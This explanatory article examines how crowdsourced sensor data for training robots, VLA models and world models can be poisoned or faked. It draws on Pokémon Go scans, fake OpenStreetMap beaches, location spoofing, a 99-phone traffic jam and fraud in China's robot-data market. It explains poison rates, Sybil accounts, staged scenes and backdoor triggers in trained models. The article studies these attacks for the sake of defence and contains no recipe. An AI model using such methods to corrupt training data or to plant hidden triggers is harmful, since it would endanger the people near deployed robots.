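# Poisoning and manipulation of crowdsourced sensor data used to train robots and world models

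## What crowdsourced sensor data is and how it reaches robots

Crowdsourced sensor data consists of images, video, positions and motion readings that many people record outside the direct control of the developer who uses them. Contributors may be game players scanning a statue with a phone, seamstresses wearing head cameras, or hobbyists with a small robot arm on a desk. Developers want their recordings because robots have no equivalent of the web's text to learn from. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026), a trade report, gives loose industry estimates that the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality real-world data for robots and that one commercially usable skill requires 2,000 to 5,000 hours. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, a report for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, 易 (2026) found nearly every company in the business complaining of a data shortage.

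Some of the recordings may be false. Data poisoning means placing false or altered examples in training data to change what a model learns. A developer who accepts files from hundreds of thousands of strangers gives each of them a small opportunity to do this. The size of that opportunity depends on how data gets from a stranger's camera to a robot's motors.

### What learns from the recordings

An embodied model perceives or acts in the physical world through a device such as a robot or vehicle. The software that steers a robot vacuum round a chair leg is one example. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an embodied model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Given images of a table and the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", it outputs the motions of an arm and gripper.

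Developers commonly train VLA models by imitation. A person performs a task while a recorder logs the camera images and the person's movements. Each recording is called an episode. Over many episodes, training adjusts the model until the movement it predicts for each image is close to the one the person made. Training treats the person's movement as correct, so if someone puts a bowl on the floor when the instruction was to put it on the plate, training pushes the model toward putting it on the floor.

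A world model predicts what will happen next, usually given an action. For example, a good one predicts that a full glass will spill if tipped. *Ground Truth*, a September 2026 essay by the research team at the mapping company Niantic Spatial, names planning and simulation as the main uses. A robot can compare sequences of actions before it moves, and developers can train robots at scale without damaging any. The team objects that current world models portray plausible places rather than actual ones. It wants simulations of the actual sites where robots will work, corrected by what the robots encounter there. That may well make better robots, but it also makes the accuracy of the recordings more important.

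Visual positioning works out a device's exact place and direction by matching its camera image to a stored 3D map. A phone app can use it to place a cartoon creature on a statue's plinth, so that the next visitor finds it in the same spot. Sidewalk robots can benefit from its accuracy. *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities*, from Science News Explores, reports that GPS is accurate to about 4.9 metres in open areas, while a city sidewalk is around 1.2 metres wide, so GPS usually cannot show whether a robot is on the sidewalk or the road. The error grows among tall buildings because they reflect the signals. Niantic Spatial says its own system is accurate to roughly 15 centimetres.

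Two kinds of map underlie that figure. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) describes the classical kind, which software builds by finding the same physical points in many overlapping photographs and calculating where the points and cameras were. The newer kind is a small neural network trained on images of one place. It stores the geometry in its parameters and, given a new photograph, returns the camera's position and orientation. Niantic had trained more than 50 million of these networks by late 2024. A local network fails on views unlike its training images, so the company is also building one large model across all places, which could estimate the unseen back of a church from thousands of other churches.

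With separate maps, false data in a scan of one square affects only that square's map. A shared model learns from every square at once, so an error in one could affect the others, but no one has published a measurement of how far the effect would extend.

### From a stranger's camera to a robot

Recording equipment has become cheap. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group proposed in February 2026 to hang an ordinary phone round the contributor's neck, and Daimon Robotics and China Mobile plan to equip members of the public with two-finger grippers, tactile gloves and head cameras. The data recorded depends on the equipment. A gripper can log the hand's motion directly, but with plain video, software has to estimate it. The estimate is often poor, so crowdsourced video contains errors even when nobody has manipulated it. *From Gameplay to Policy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared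 motion logs from a virtual-reality game with a well-known set of first-person kitchen videos. In the videos, the hand signal dropped out about once every two seconds, ten times as often as in the game. The video set also carried 89,977 manual labels, while the game needed none.

The contributor then uploads the file, often with a time, a position and some details about the device. From then on, the developer has only what was uploaded and cannot observe the scene directly.

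Companies then check the data, but the volume leaves little room for human review. The online retailer JD.com said in April 2026 that its project processed hundreds of thousands of entries a day and that, by its own count, 95 percent of the data was valid. Mifeng, a Chinese data company, pays contributors a base rate of 20 yuan per valid hour, according to 易, and discards invalid video. "Valid" here means usable, so a sharp, complete, well-lit recording of something untrue may still count as valid.

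Developers often pre-train a robot on plentiful crowd data, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of expert demonstrations. In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let visitors operate it by moving a matching pair of arms. Pre-training on the visitors' episodes improved the final robot's performance by up to 20 percent compared with training on expert demonstrations alone. Later experiments bear on whether fine-tuning on expert data corrects what a robot learned from the crowd data.

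A developer may also use recordings to build a simulated environment or train a world model, and then use either one to generate synthetic training data. One false recording can affect many generated ones, which are hard to trace back to a contributor.

Robots can also supply sensor data after they are deployed. In *The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale*, Hayden (2026) describes Niantic Spatial's plan for machines to query a shared 3D map for their position and send their own sensor readings back to it, so that a robot entering an area can build on what earlier ones recorded. Most of this has yet to be implemented. Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company with about 1,000 sidewalk delivery robots, already runs a simpler version. It stores what its robots record about fallen scooters and construction zones for other robots to use. Fortune (2026) reported that Coco now also passes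 the data to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people.

Hayden addresses noisy sensors and uneven data quality, and points to the company's long experience with data from millions of phones. Noise is easier to handle than manipulation, because averaging many readings removes random errors but not an error that someone has deliberately introduced into many of them.

### Niantic's scans and the Coco robots

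The best-known of these collections began in Pokémon Go. Niantic, then the game's maker, let players scan public landmarks with their phones and upload the scans, typically for a reward in the game. In November 2024, Brachmann and Prisacariu reported 10 million scanned locations, of which just over 1 million were live in the positioning service. They also reported about 1 million new scans a week, each with hundreds of images. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) put the total at 30 billion images. Kotaku, citing Dutch newspaper reports, gave the figure as 30 billion scans, which must be a mistake because collecting that many at a million a week would have taken more than five centuries.

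The developer Scopely acquired the games in 2025, while Niantic Spatial kept the mapping technology and the old scans. By mid-2026, Niantic Spatial had told Kotaku that scanning in Pokémon Go had ended and that the game no longer shared data with it. The company said the scans had been "one component" in training its models, and that the models were the product of that training, not a copy of the scans. This is more reassuring about privacy than about poisoning, because ending the collection does not undo whatever the models learned from the scans.

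Other contributors have replaced the players. Niantic Spatial still offers Scaniverse, a free phone-scanning app with a shared global map. In August, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) described a partnership that brings in imagery from drone owners, who are coordinated through a partner's software. The company also told Gioino that its model increasingly learns from data generated by business customers.

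Pokémon players' scans have only a limited role in steering delivery robots. Niantic Spatial (2026) announced in March that it would supply Coco with visual positioning, mainly for streets where GPS fails and for pick-up points that need precision. Gioino wrote that the model was now being deployed to navigate the fleet, but in the same article Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, called the work "very early". Some time after April, Science News Explores described engineers as still fitting the system to robots that relied on detailed maps, many sensors and GPS. The scans helped train a positioning system that Coco is adding to several others. A false map could put a robot in the road only if those other systems failed to correct the error, and nobody outside the companies knows how the robots handle conflicting position data.

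The system has also changed since players made their scans. A second version, introduced in April, has two modes (Hayden, 2026, *Ground Truth*). At sites somebody has already scanned, it returns full position and orientation to near-centimetre precision. Elsewhere it returns a coarser position and heading from ordinary maps, terrain models, live video and the device's motion sensors. Niantic Spatial's documentation shows that the estimate also uses GPS and compass readings. Brian McClendon, who led the work, calls the data behind the coarser mode a "quick cheat sheet" and will not say where it came from, so outsiders cannot work out how much of it strangers supplied.

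Coco is growing. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, reported its arrival in London in October, with five more English towns and cities to follow. Musa (2026), in *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*, reported that its robots have travelled more than a million miles.

### Paid video, shared episodes and games

Paid first-person video is now the larger business. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, launched an app called Index in August 2026 that pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October, according to its chief executive, contributors in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million videos. JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people. In a pilot in the city of Chenzhou, China Mobile aims to collect a million hours a year with 1,000 sets of equipment, or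 nearly three hours a day for each set. Plans of this size may slip, but the demand looks real. 易 reports that Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 on more than 400,000 hours of human first-person data, and that progress on 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent.

Intermediaries handle much of the trade in crowdsourced sensor data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) profiles Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers for video and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories. A laboratory that buys data this way never deals with the people who recorded it and depends on the seller's checks.

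Hobbyists share episodes for free through LeRobot, an open-source project of the company Hugging Face that gives owners of low-cost robot arms a common file format and a public place to upload recordings. Researchers trained SmolVLA, a small VLA model later used in a poisoning experiment, on such community data. Unlike with household video, the contributor supplies the robot's actions as well as the images, so training can use those actions directly as the right answers.

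Games offer a way to get such actions without paying for every hour. In *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025), players operate real robot arms over the internet, and adding their episodes to the training data raised success on tasks outside the game by 16 to 56 percent. But each player still needs a robot to operate. Project Kitchen, a virtual-reality cooking game by Li and colleagues, needs no robot. It records 26 joints in each hand and the positions of the objects 30 times a second. The game has to check whether a player has poured enough into the bowl, and the same check labels the recording.

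Game2Policy, their method for transferring this play to a robot, extracts the point where the hand made contact and where the hand went from there. It doesn't copy the hand's full motion because a gripper moves differently. A small network learns to predict both from a single image and passes its predictions to the robot's controller as hints. With 10 hours of collected play and ten remote-controlled demonstrations per task, a humanoid robot succeeded in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 30 of 60 without the game data. An otherwise identical system that had never trained on the game succeeded in 28, so the gain came from the play data rather than the extra network. However, each system had only 60 trials, and the difference is of borderline statistical significance.

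The simulation results are steadier and more relevant to poisoning. Across three types of controller, game data added 10.0 percentage points when the robot had five demonstrations per task and 4.3 when it had fifty. The study did not involve poisoned data, but if false data behaves like true data, it will have the most influence where a developer has the fewest trusted demonstrations, which is also where crowdsourcing is most attractive.

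### Opting in and merely being there

In opt-in collection, contributors deliberately provide data, for example by pressing a button to scan or accepting a paid task. Passive collection gathers data as a by-product of another activity, such as a delivery robot filming the street on its way to a customer. Reports on Pokémon Go have often confused the two. Brachmann and Prisacariu's article gives Niantic's response: "Merely walking around playing our games does not train an AI model." Players had to go to a particular public place and choose to scan it. Carter (2024), in *Niantic's new AI model*, reported both the accusation that players had unknowingly built the model and the company's confirmation that its positioning system used scans from players who opted in. Both can be true, because a player who chose to submit a scan in 2021 may have had no idea that it would be used for a pizza delivery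 robot in 2026.

Paid workers don't always choose to record data for robots. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women who opt in, recording their own housework for money. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a packer at a textile factory in Karur wears a camera for the third time because somebody told her to, and learns its purpose from the reporter.

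The difference affects the risk of false data as well as consent. People who do not know what a recording is for can hardly tailor it to mislead a robot. Contributors who opt in choose what to film, and being rewarded per scan or per hour gives some of them a reason to send worthless data. Pokémon Go players never found out whether their scans were any good. Kathleen Tuite, who made an early photo-mapping game, recalled getting no feedback when she scanned in Pokémon Go.

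### How false data gets in, and what it does

People who submit junk data just to collect the reward are not poisoning the dataset in the strict sense, since they do not care what the model learns, but the damage can look the same. Resale and fake orders in the paid-video market mostly fall into this category.

The most direct way to manipulate crowdsourced sensor data is to falsify the recording. Someone can edit the video or use spoofing, which means making a device or service record a false position or sensor reading. A developer may be able to catch this by checking the data's provenance, a record of which device made it, when and where, and what has happened to it since.

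In a staged scene, somebody has arranged what is in front of a genuine camera. The recorded position is correct and nobody has altered the file, so proof that an unmodified camera made the video would be accurate but would not reveal the staging.

Coordinated contributors may use false recordings or staged scenes, and their submissions also support one another. A map builder can reasonably trust matching data about a wall from ten phones if ten separate people hold them. One party can easily fake this agreement with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts or simulated devices that it runs and presents as separate people.

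The size of a dataset matters because it affects the poison rate, the share of the training data that an attacker has altered or supplied. If *m* of *N* examples are the attacker's, the rate is *m*/*N*. Under JD's plan, the average contributor would supply about 17 of 10 million hours, so one dishonest person would typically account for less than two parts in a million. But a rate calculated over the whole dataset can mislead. Ten false scans are 0.001 percent of a million scans, but 10 percent of the hundred that cover one square. Brachmann and Prisacariu concede that even a vast global dataset will often have little data for a given place. For a map of one place, or a skill that few people have demonstrated, *N* is the number of examples of that place or skill.

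Poisoning training data differs from deceiving a finished model. Putting a misleading picture in front of a robot, or spoofing its GPS signal during a delivery, does not change the training data, and the fault ends when the picture or signal is removed. A poisoned model stays faulty wherever it runs until the developer retrains or replaces it. Attacks on visual positioning fall between the two. A false scan corrupts the stored map, which then gives a wrong position to a robot whose driving software is sound.

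Poisoning can have a general or a targeted effect. General degradation makes a model worse at everything. For example, the gripper misses more often or the position drifts. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting this. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only in one place, on one task or under one condition. The best-studied form is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a word, an object or a robot pose. A clean model and a backdoored one could get the same score in sixty trials without the trigger.

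## Reported cases of false data in games and public maps

Pokémon Go takes its map data from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain and anyone may edit. The kind of place the map shows at a spot affects which creatures appear there. A player who wants a particular creature can travel to the right kind of place or add a false one to the map nearby.

### The fake beaches of 2024

In spring 2024, Pokémon Go divided its world into "biomes" such as beach, city and forest. One new creature, Wiglett, appeared only on beaches. According to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Invent Fake Beaches on Real Maps*, a member of OpenStreetMap's forum reported on 27 April that two users in Italy were marking beaches where none existed. The member knew about the change to the game and guessed that the users were trying to make Wiglett appear.

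Other volunteers then searched for newly drawn beaches. In the forum thread *Beware of fake beaches (Pokémon Go)*, one of them listed the fifteen accounts that had created the most beaches in the past week. Together they had drawn 657, and three accounts with similar names had drawn 435 of those. Another volunteer suspected that one person was running several accounts, which would make them Sybil accounts. These totals included real beaches, so the number of fakes was lower.

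Volunteers had to work to tell the fake beaches from the real ones. One wrote that most of the culprits "just add a random beach and hope nobody notices". But many newcomers were adding real beaches, and another volunteer wondered whether a vandal was mixing in good edits on purpose to slow the review. Some cases were arguable, since a gravel river bank is a beach under some definitions. Volunteers reverted the edits that looked fake and left a few that looked reasonable. Experienced members advised the others to welcome newcomers and ask questions before telling them they were wrong.

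The Data Working Group can block accounts, and its penalties varied considerably. Snijder, writing for the group, gave one player a zero-hour block, in effect a warning, and thanked Pokémon players in general for adding real footpaths, parks and water. Plack, another member, blocked an account for ten years but offered to review the block if the owner explained the edits and promised to stop.

### What the repairs show

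Similar waves of fake parks had appeared for years. In an April 2018 message, *New wave of Pokémon Go mappers*, Reichert warned OpenStreetMap's mailing list that the game seemed to have updated its map data and that new users were adding parks, "some or many of them" fictional.

*Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap* (Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues, 2019) measured the vandalism by tracing it from the edits that repaired it. Editors attach a comment to each batch of changes, and the researchers searched those comments for "Pokémon" together with "revert", "remove" or "delete". Some comments gave the number of the batch being undone. For others, the researchers looked up the previous version of each repaired object to see who had made that version.

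They identified 676 vandals and 148 people who had fixed their edits. The median vandal's account was 35 minutes old, and the median fixer's was 4.8 years old. Volunteers fixed half of the vandalism within 8.5 hours and two-thirds within a day. The mean time to repair was about 19 days because a few false edits remained much longer, in one case about two years.

For a company that copies the map, the mean survival time of false edits matters more than the median. If vandals make false edits at a steady rate, the number on the map at any moment is that rate multiplied by the mean survival time. At ten false edits a day, a copy would contain about four if the mean were 8.5 hours and about 190 if it were 19 days. Repairs to the public map don't reach the copy until the company updates it, and edits often took several months to reach Pokémon Go.

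In the journal article that followed, *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games*, Juhász, Novack and colleagues (2020) concluded that volunteers discovered most harmful edits quickly and were getting faster. It is hard to tell from repairs whether most harmful edits were discovered quickly, because the search could find only vandalism that somebody had noticed, undone and labelled as Pokémon-related. The evidence that volunteers were getting faster is also weak, because a false edit from the last months of the study could enter the data only if someone had fixed it within those months. The absence of slower repairs to recent vandalism would make the volunteers look faster over time even if they were not.

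The article's description of the vandals is better supported. It describes their activity as short-lived and sporadic, while a small, dedicated group kept up the repairs. In a mailing-list discussion, *Responding to vandalism*, a volunteer who had cleaned up Pokémon edits in Germany similarly reported that most of these players never edited the map again.

### Spoofed locations

Other players falsify their own position instead of the map. This spoofing lets them move around the game's world without leaving home. GamesIndustry.biz described spoofers placing strong Pokémon in distant gyms, which players compete to control, and immediately retaking any gym they lost.

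In *Technical cheating prevention in location-based games*, Laato, Koivunen and colleagues (2021) studied how Niantic tried to stop this. They examined the Android app and the services it contacted, and read the company's statements and players' forums. They sent no false data themselves and could not see what happened on Niantic's servers, so parts of their account are educated guesses.

As one defence, Niantic's app used a Google service to check whether the phone's owner had removed the operating system's restrictions, since removing them makes it easy to falsify sensor readings. This is a form of attestation, meaning cryptographic proof that data or a message came from genuine, unmodified hardware or software. Other checks look for impossible behaviour, such as a player crossing the world faster than an aeroplane. Niantic could also compare the reported position with readings from the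 phone's other sensors, which change constantly while someone is carrying the phone, but Laato and colleagues found no proof that it did so to catch cheats.

These measures did not end spoofing. In March 2021 the researchers found a public forum listing many ways to spoof on both modified and unmodified phones, and they called false sensor data "a huge unsolved issue" for the industry.

Niantic (2019) announced action against more than 500,000 accounts that had used cheating apps in two of its games. Kotaku's *Pokémon Go Devs Have Punished Over 5 Million Cheaters Since 2020* reported Niantic's later total of over 5 million punished players across three games, with more than 1 million permanent bans. Niantic also said that 90 percent of players who received a warning stopped cheating immediately. Laato and colleagues doubted this, because a player can open a new account and keep cheating.

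For years Niantic punished cheaters in waves, which made it hard for them to work out what had given them away. Niantic (2022) said that better detection would let it punish them continuously. That limits the damage each cheater can do, but it also gives cheaters quicker feedback about which behaviour to avoid. PocketGamer.biz also reported that Niantic was reversing penalties it had wrongly imposed on honest players.

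The rules stayed in force after the games were sold. Scopely Explore's *Player Guidelines*, which now cover Pokémon Go, forbid spoofing and the use of multiple accounts to get around the rules of play. Niantic Spatial has a similar ban in Ingress, an older location game. Niantic Spatial's *Three-Strike Discipline Policy* sets out a warning of about seven days, then a suspension of about thirty days, then a permanent ban.

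All these penalties apply to accounts, so a ban prevents further uploads but does not remove data already contributed to a map or model. In most cases there would be nothing to remove, because a spoofer who only catches Pokémon has not submitted a scan.

### A traffic jam made of phones

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart being moved through the city with 99 smartphones in it, all running Google Maps. The app showed a traffic jam on the streets around the cart, though they were nearly empty. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, and that Weckert spent more than a year borrowing and renting the phones.

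The phones accurately reported their positions and low speeds, but Google wrongly inferred that so many slow phones meant a road full of slow cars. As with a staged scene, neither a check for spoofed positions nor attestation would have detected a problem.

The same error can happen by accident. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration. He was walking in a dense crowd and saw that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam, although there was hardly a car nearby.

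Data from real traffic could correct the false traffic jam. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports Weckert as saying that the map went back to showing normal traffic when a car drove past the cart at normal speed. When the street was otherwise empty, all of its traffic data came from the phones in the cart.

Weckert kept the date of the performance secret to protect the accounts people had lent him, which makes the event hard to verify independently. Still, there are good reasons to believe it happened. A Google Maps engineer wrote that it was possible, and other people later produced their own jams, one with as few as 20 phones. Google did not dispute it and said it loved creative uses of Maps.

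The effect on real traffic is less certain. In his description of the work, published with an essay by Ahlert (2020) in *Google Maps Hacks*, Weckert says that turning a green street red sends drivers another way. The app should reroute drivers around a jam, but the published accounts do not identify any driver who took a detour. Weckert needed a cartload of real phones, whereas researchers who tested the navigation app Waze used simulated ones.

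### Rewards, rivals and useful edits

None of these cases is data poisoning in the strict sense. In nearly all of them, people wanted a reward and did not care what happened to the data. The people who drew beaches wanted a Wiglett, and the spoofers wanted gyms and rare Pokémon. Laato and colleagues note that money is the main motive for technical cheating in online games generally, since players can sell strong accounts.

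Some contributors entered false data without meaning to deceive anyone. In early 2017, Neis queried 283 suspicious batches of OpenStreetMap edits, many of them connected with Pokémon, and classed 45 percent as vandalism (*Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, 2017). Only 20 of the people responsible replied, and several of them had not realised that their changes would go into the live map.

Players seeking rewards are relatively easy to catch because they tend to use new accounts, arrive just after a change to the game and draw features that are valuable in it. Somebody who wanted to mislead a delivery robot would have no reason to draw beaches and could work slowly from an old account. The volunteers' success against players is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a patient saboteur.

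A volunteer in the beach thread recalled a case closer to sabotage. A user had added fake schools and enlarged real ones to spoil the game for others, apparently believing that Pokémon would not appear at schools. The user had also enthusiastically removed other players' fake parks, which made the harmful edits harder to spot among the useful ones.

Many players improved the map. In *How an augmented reality game (Pokémon GO) affected volunteer contributions to OpenStreetMap*, Johnson (2019) studied South Korea, the only country where the game used OpenStreetMap from launch. An average of 15 people a day edited the country's map in the two weeks before the launch, compared with 584 a day in the week after. Daily edits rose from about 4,000 to about 70,000. Activity returned to normal after a month and a half, by which time the map had gained more than a million extra edits.

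Johnson counted those edits but did not check how many were accurate. In a survey of 407 contributors, most of whom started mapping because of the game, 317 said they wanted to improve the map's appearance in the game and 257 wanted to change which Pokémon appeared. Respondents could choose both, and vandals may not have answered truthfully. Edits made for these reasons can still be accurate. According to OpenStreetMap's own history, players added many real roads and buildings in good faith, but also invented parks and deleted schools. A service that rejected every edit with a gaming motive would lose the real additions too.

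### Scans, robots and what goes unnoticed

The case closest to robot training data involves the scans that Niantic collected for its 3D maps. Mein-MMO's *Pokémon GO* reported that some players collected the reward for scanning a landmark by filming the ground or covering the camera as they walked. For some, the reason was not just laziness, since the game could ask them to film near a playground or hospital. According to Future Game Releases' *Pokemon Go AR Scans Won’t be Available for Players who Submitted Low-Quality* (2023), Niantic confirmed in May 2023 that it was withdrawing the feature from players with a history of low-quality scans. A video of pavement is useless for mapping a statue, but it is easy to recognise and discard. None of these reports describes a sharp scan of an altered scene, which would be harder to detect.

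None of the published accounts in this group describes false data harming a deployed robot or a model that drives a vehicle, or making a robot do something wrong. The fake beaches affected a public map, the spoofers affected a game, and Weckert's phones affected a traffic display. These cases do show that people will supply false data for quite small rewards.

The reported cases also cannot show how often manipulation succeeds unnoticed. *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018), a State of the Map talk on work at the mapping company Mapbox, put vandalism at 0.2 percent of OpenStreetMap's 30,000 daily batches of edits, or about 60 a day, with ten times as many that were merely poor. But reviewers can count only the vandalism they recognise. Niantic's totals have the same limitation, and a rise in punishments could mean more cheating or better detection. Estimating what reviewers miss would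 require checking a random sample of entries, including ones that look normal, against the actual places. Neis started from suspicious edits and Juhász and colleagues from repairs, so neither study can provide that estimate.

OpenStreetMap is also unusually easy to study because its edit history is public. An outsider can see which account drew a false beach and when, and a volunteer can delete it. Niantic's scans and most companies' robot recordings are private.

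## Reports from the market in paid robot training data

Most of what is publicly known about fraud in the market for recordings used to train robots comes from people who work in that market. Several of them spoke to Chinese journalists in 2026. Nearly all had something to sell, and they sometimes contradict one another.

The fullest account is 黄 (2026), *数采商眼里的具身智能*, an October report for the business magazine Caijing. It relies on one data vendor, given the pseudonym Lao Tai, who manages more than a thousand contributors in small Chinese towns. He has a reason to disparage cheap data of unknown origin, because it undercuts his prices. But he also admits to taking part in a sham deal, which he is unlikely to have invented because it makes him look bad.

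### Subcontractors and second copies

Lao Tai takes orders from robot makers and developers of robot models. One client wanted hundreds of thousands of hours of data within a month. He sends recording equipment to housekeeping firms, labour agencies and crowdsourcing teams, which pass the work on to others. In one chain he describes, the buyer paid 120 yuan for each hour of data, but after five or six middlemen took their share, only 5 yuan was left for the people who recorded it in a village.

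Anyone in such a chain can keep a copy. Some people copied the memory card, so Lao Tai developed a headband that encrypts the video and uploads it without storing it. Recording teams then got around the encryption by placing their own camera beside the customer's device, or by tying two phones together with a rubber band and keeping the second phone's video.

Contracts usually forbid customers to resell the data, but Lao Tai says the ban is hard to enforce: "You sell it once, he can sell it five times." One robot maker told him it would resell the data it bought from him to bring in revenue while it prepared for a stock-market listing. *机器人低质数据泛滥* (彭, 2026) reports that Yao Maoqing, chair of the data company Mifeng, also complained of sellers who offer the same data again at a low price. His complaint gives Lao Tai's account some support, though Mifeng competes with those sellers.

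Reselling data can also be legitimate. Lightwheel, a Chinese company that generates robot data in simulation, has delivered more than a million hours and sells its data more than ten times over, according to 虎嗅's *帮机器人“搞数据”* (2026).

Contributors also submit recordings they did not make. In *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, an article about apps that pay for household video, Patel of the data company Kled calls fraud detection the company's most important focus of the past year. People often try to upload videos they downloaded from the internet.

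### Prices and usable hours

In 凤凰网科技's *机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元* (2026), Lao Tai says that single-camera video sold for more than 200 yuan an hour last year and for just over 100 this year. He also says that raw single-camera video actually sells for 15 to 20 yuan an hour, and data of unknown origin for 3 to 5. The article warns that these prices cover different sources and delivery terms. In November, 易 gave a range of 100 to 300 yuan for data recorded without a robot.

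The lowest prices are suspicious because Lao Tai pays shopkeepers at least 30 yuan an hour to record. He infers that data sold at 3 yuan an hour usually comes from long subcontracting chains or from copies that somebody kept. A low price alone does not prove theft, because a company clearing unsold stock might also accept less than it paid. Even openly sold data may be priced below cost. Recordings made by operating a robot sell for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. In *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, insidecm estimated from the robot maker AgiBot's disclosures that the labour alone costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan an hour.

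Sun Xiao, a project manager at another vendor in Hangzhou, reported a gross margin of about 30 percent and more orders than the company could fill, according to 雨谷 (2026), in *B面具身智能*. The company had been collecting robot data for less than two months and was recruiting heavily, so it had reason to sound optimistic. It may also have been selling a different product, since Sun showed the reporter a gripper device rather than a head camera.

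彭 repeated a story circulating in the market that a company had bought a million hours of data and could use only 10 to 20 percent of it. Yao said this had happened, but the report does not identify the buyer. Mifeng benefits if buyers come to distrust cheap ready-made data. Chen reported in *Hype or real cash flow* that AgiBot, which set up Mifeng, sells robot data itself.

Yao blames the waste mainly on vendors who record video before finding buyers, which has produced far too much footage of people folding clothes. "Unusable" here mostly means unneeded, so the figure measures something different from JD.com's count of valid data. A usable hour costs 75 yuan if video costs 15 yuan an hour and a fifth of it is usable, or 200 yuan if video costs 20 yuan an hour and a tenth is usable. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's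 estimate that preparing the video costs a further 500 to 700 yuan an hour.

Buyers have become more careful. Lao Tai says most pay nothing in advance and inspect a sample before deciding. Some robot makers also run software that compares the data on offer with data they already own. This can catch a recording the buyer has bought before, but not one sold only to a rival. When two phones film the same event, the second video is a different file from a slightly different angle, so the software has to recognise the event itself. The reports do not give a success rate for this.

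Ant Group's robotics company largely stopped buying ready-made data early in 2025, according to *机器人，吃不了“粗粮”* (彭, 2026). The company now specifies the tasks and scenes it needs and receives recordings in a continuous stream. This should reveal problems sooner than a single large delivery would.

### Orders without data

Lao Tai's sham deal was worth several million yuan. One company signed a contract to buy hardware and the other signed one to buy data, but neither delivered anything. They passed the money back and forth, and both recorded revenue. 凤凰网科技's *没交货也能做出数百万元订单？* (2026) attributes the details to an anonymous source and names none of the companies.

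A larger dispute concerns collection centres, where staff operate robots to record episodes. *遍地开花的数采中心，开始批量露馅* (易, 2026) counted 106 in China by August, 84 of them operating. *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣 业内人士怎么看？* (叶, 2026) describes how some are financed. A robot maker and a local government set up a centre together, the centre buys the maker's robots, and the maker later buys the data for a smaller sum. These centres own robots and make recordings, so the arrangement differs from Lao Tai's deal. Critics complain that the revenue does not reflect real demand.

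Shao Tianlan, founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, publicly made that accusation against the robot maker Galbot, according to 霞光AI实验室's *机器人的数据生意* (2026). Galbot replied that it did not want to join a war of words. The former operator of a Beijing centre said it had sold some of its data, but a partner in the project told 胡 (*具身赛道“遮羞布”被揭开*, 2026) that it could not verify this claim.

Deals of this kind make sales figures a poor guide to how much data exists. Undelivered data can't poison a model, but the deals may also weaken checking. A company that wants an order to record in its accounts has little reason to watch the videos, and it may later sell them to someone who trains on them.

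### Why resale helps a poisoner

In the September report, 彭 compares repetitive, low-quality data to feeding robots poison. The comparison is loose because people who resell stolen videos, like the players who sent in junk scans, do not care what a robot learns from the data. A stolen video of someone folding a shirt correctly also still shows the correct way to fold it.

Resale can still make poisoning more effective. Suppose a dataset has *N* hours, *m* of them false, and the developer unknowingly buys the false batch *k* times in all. The poison rate rises from *m*/*N* to *km*/(*N* + (*k* − 1)*m*). With 1,000 false hours in a million, buying the batch five times raises the rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

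Copies can also look like independent evidence. Two phones tied together produce two genuine recordings of one event, and if those recordings reach the developer through different sellers, they appear to come from two contributors.

Subcontracting and repackaging probably do the most harm by making contributors hard to trace. A developer who finds a malicious episode will want to remove everything else from the same contributor, but after the data has changed hands several times, no one may know who that was, and the contributor's other recordings may have arrived under other sellers' names. Signed recordings could preserve some of this information if intermediaries kept the signatures.

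### How honest recordings mislead a robot

An experiment by researchers at Mifeng, whose English name is Maniformer, shows why a bad result does not prove bad intent. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), they placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial view and trained a VLA model, π0.5, to pick it up with the nearer hand. They compared three ways of recording the demonstrations and tested each resulting model 30 times.

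| How the operator recorded | Correct arm | Block picked and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

In the first method, the operator always chose correctly, but the robot's cameras recorded nothing that showed why. The opening image looked the same whether the block was on the left or the right, so the training data paired one image with two answers. If each answer is correct half the time, the best the model can learn is P(left arm | image) = 1/2. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make its estimate of that probability more precise.

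Sharing the view barely helped until the operator also used it to look for the block. 彭 reported the first and third results but left out the second, which makes a shared view seem sufficient. The gap of 47 percentage points between the second and third methods is well beyond chance (95 percent confidence interval 27 to 64), but the gap in completed tasks, 12 of 30 against 18 of 30, could be due to chance.

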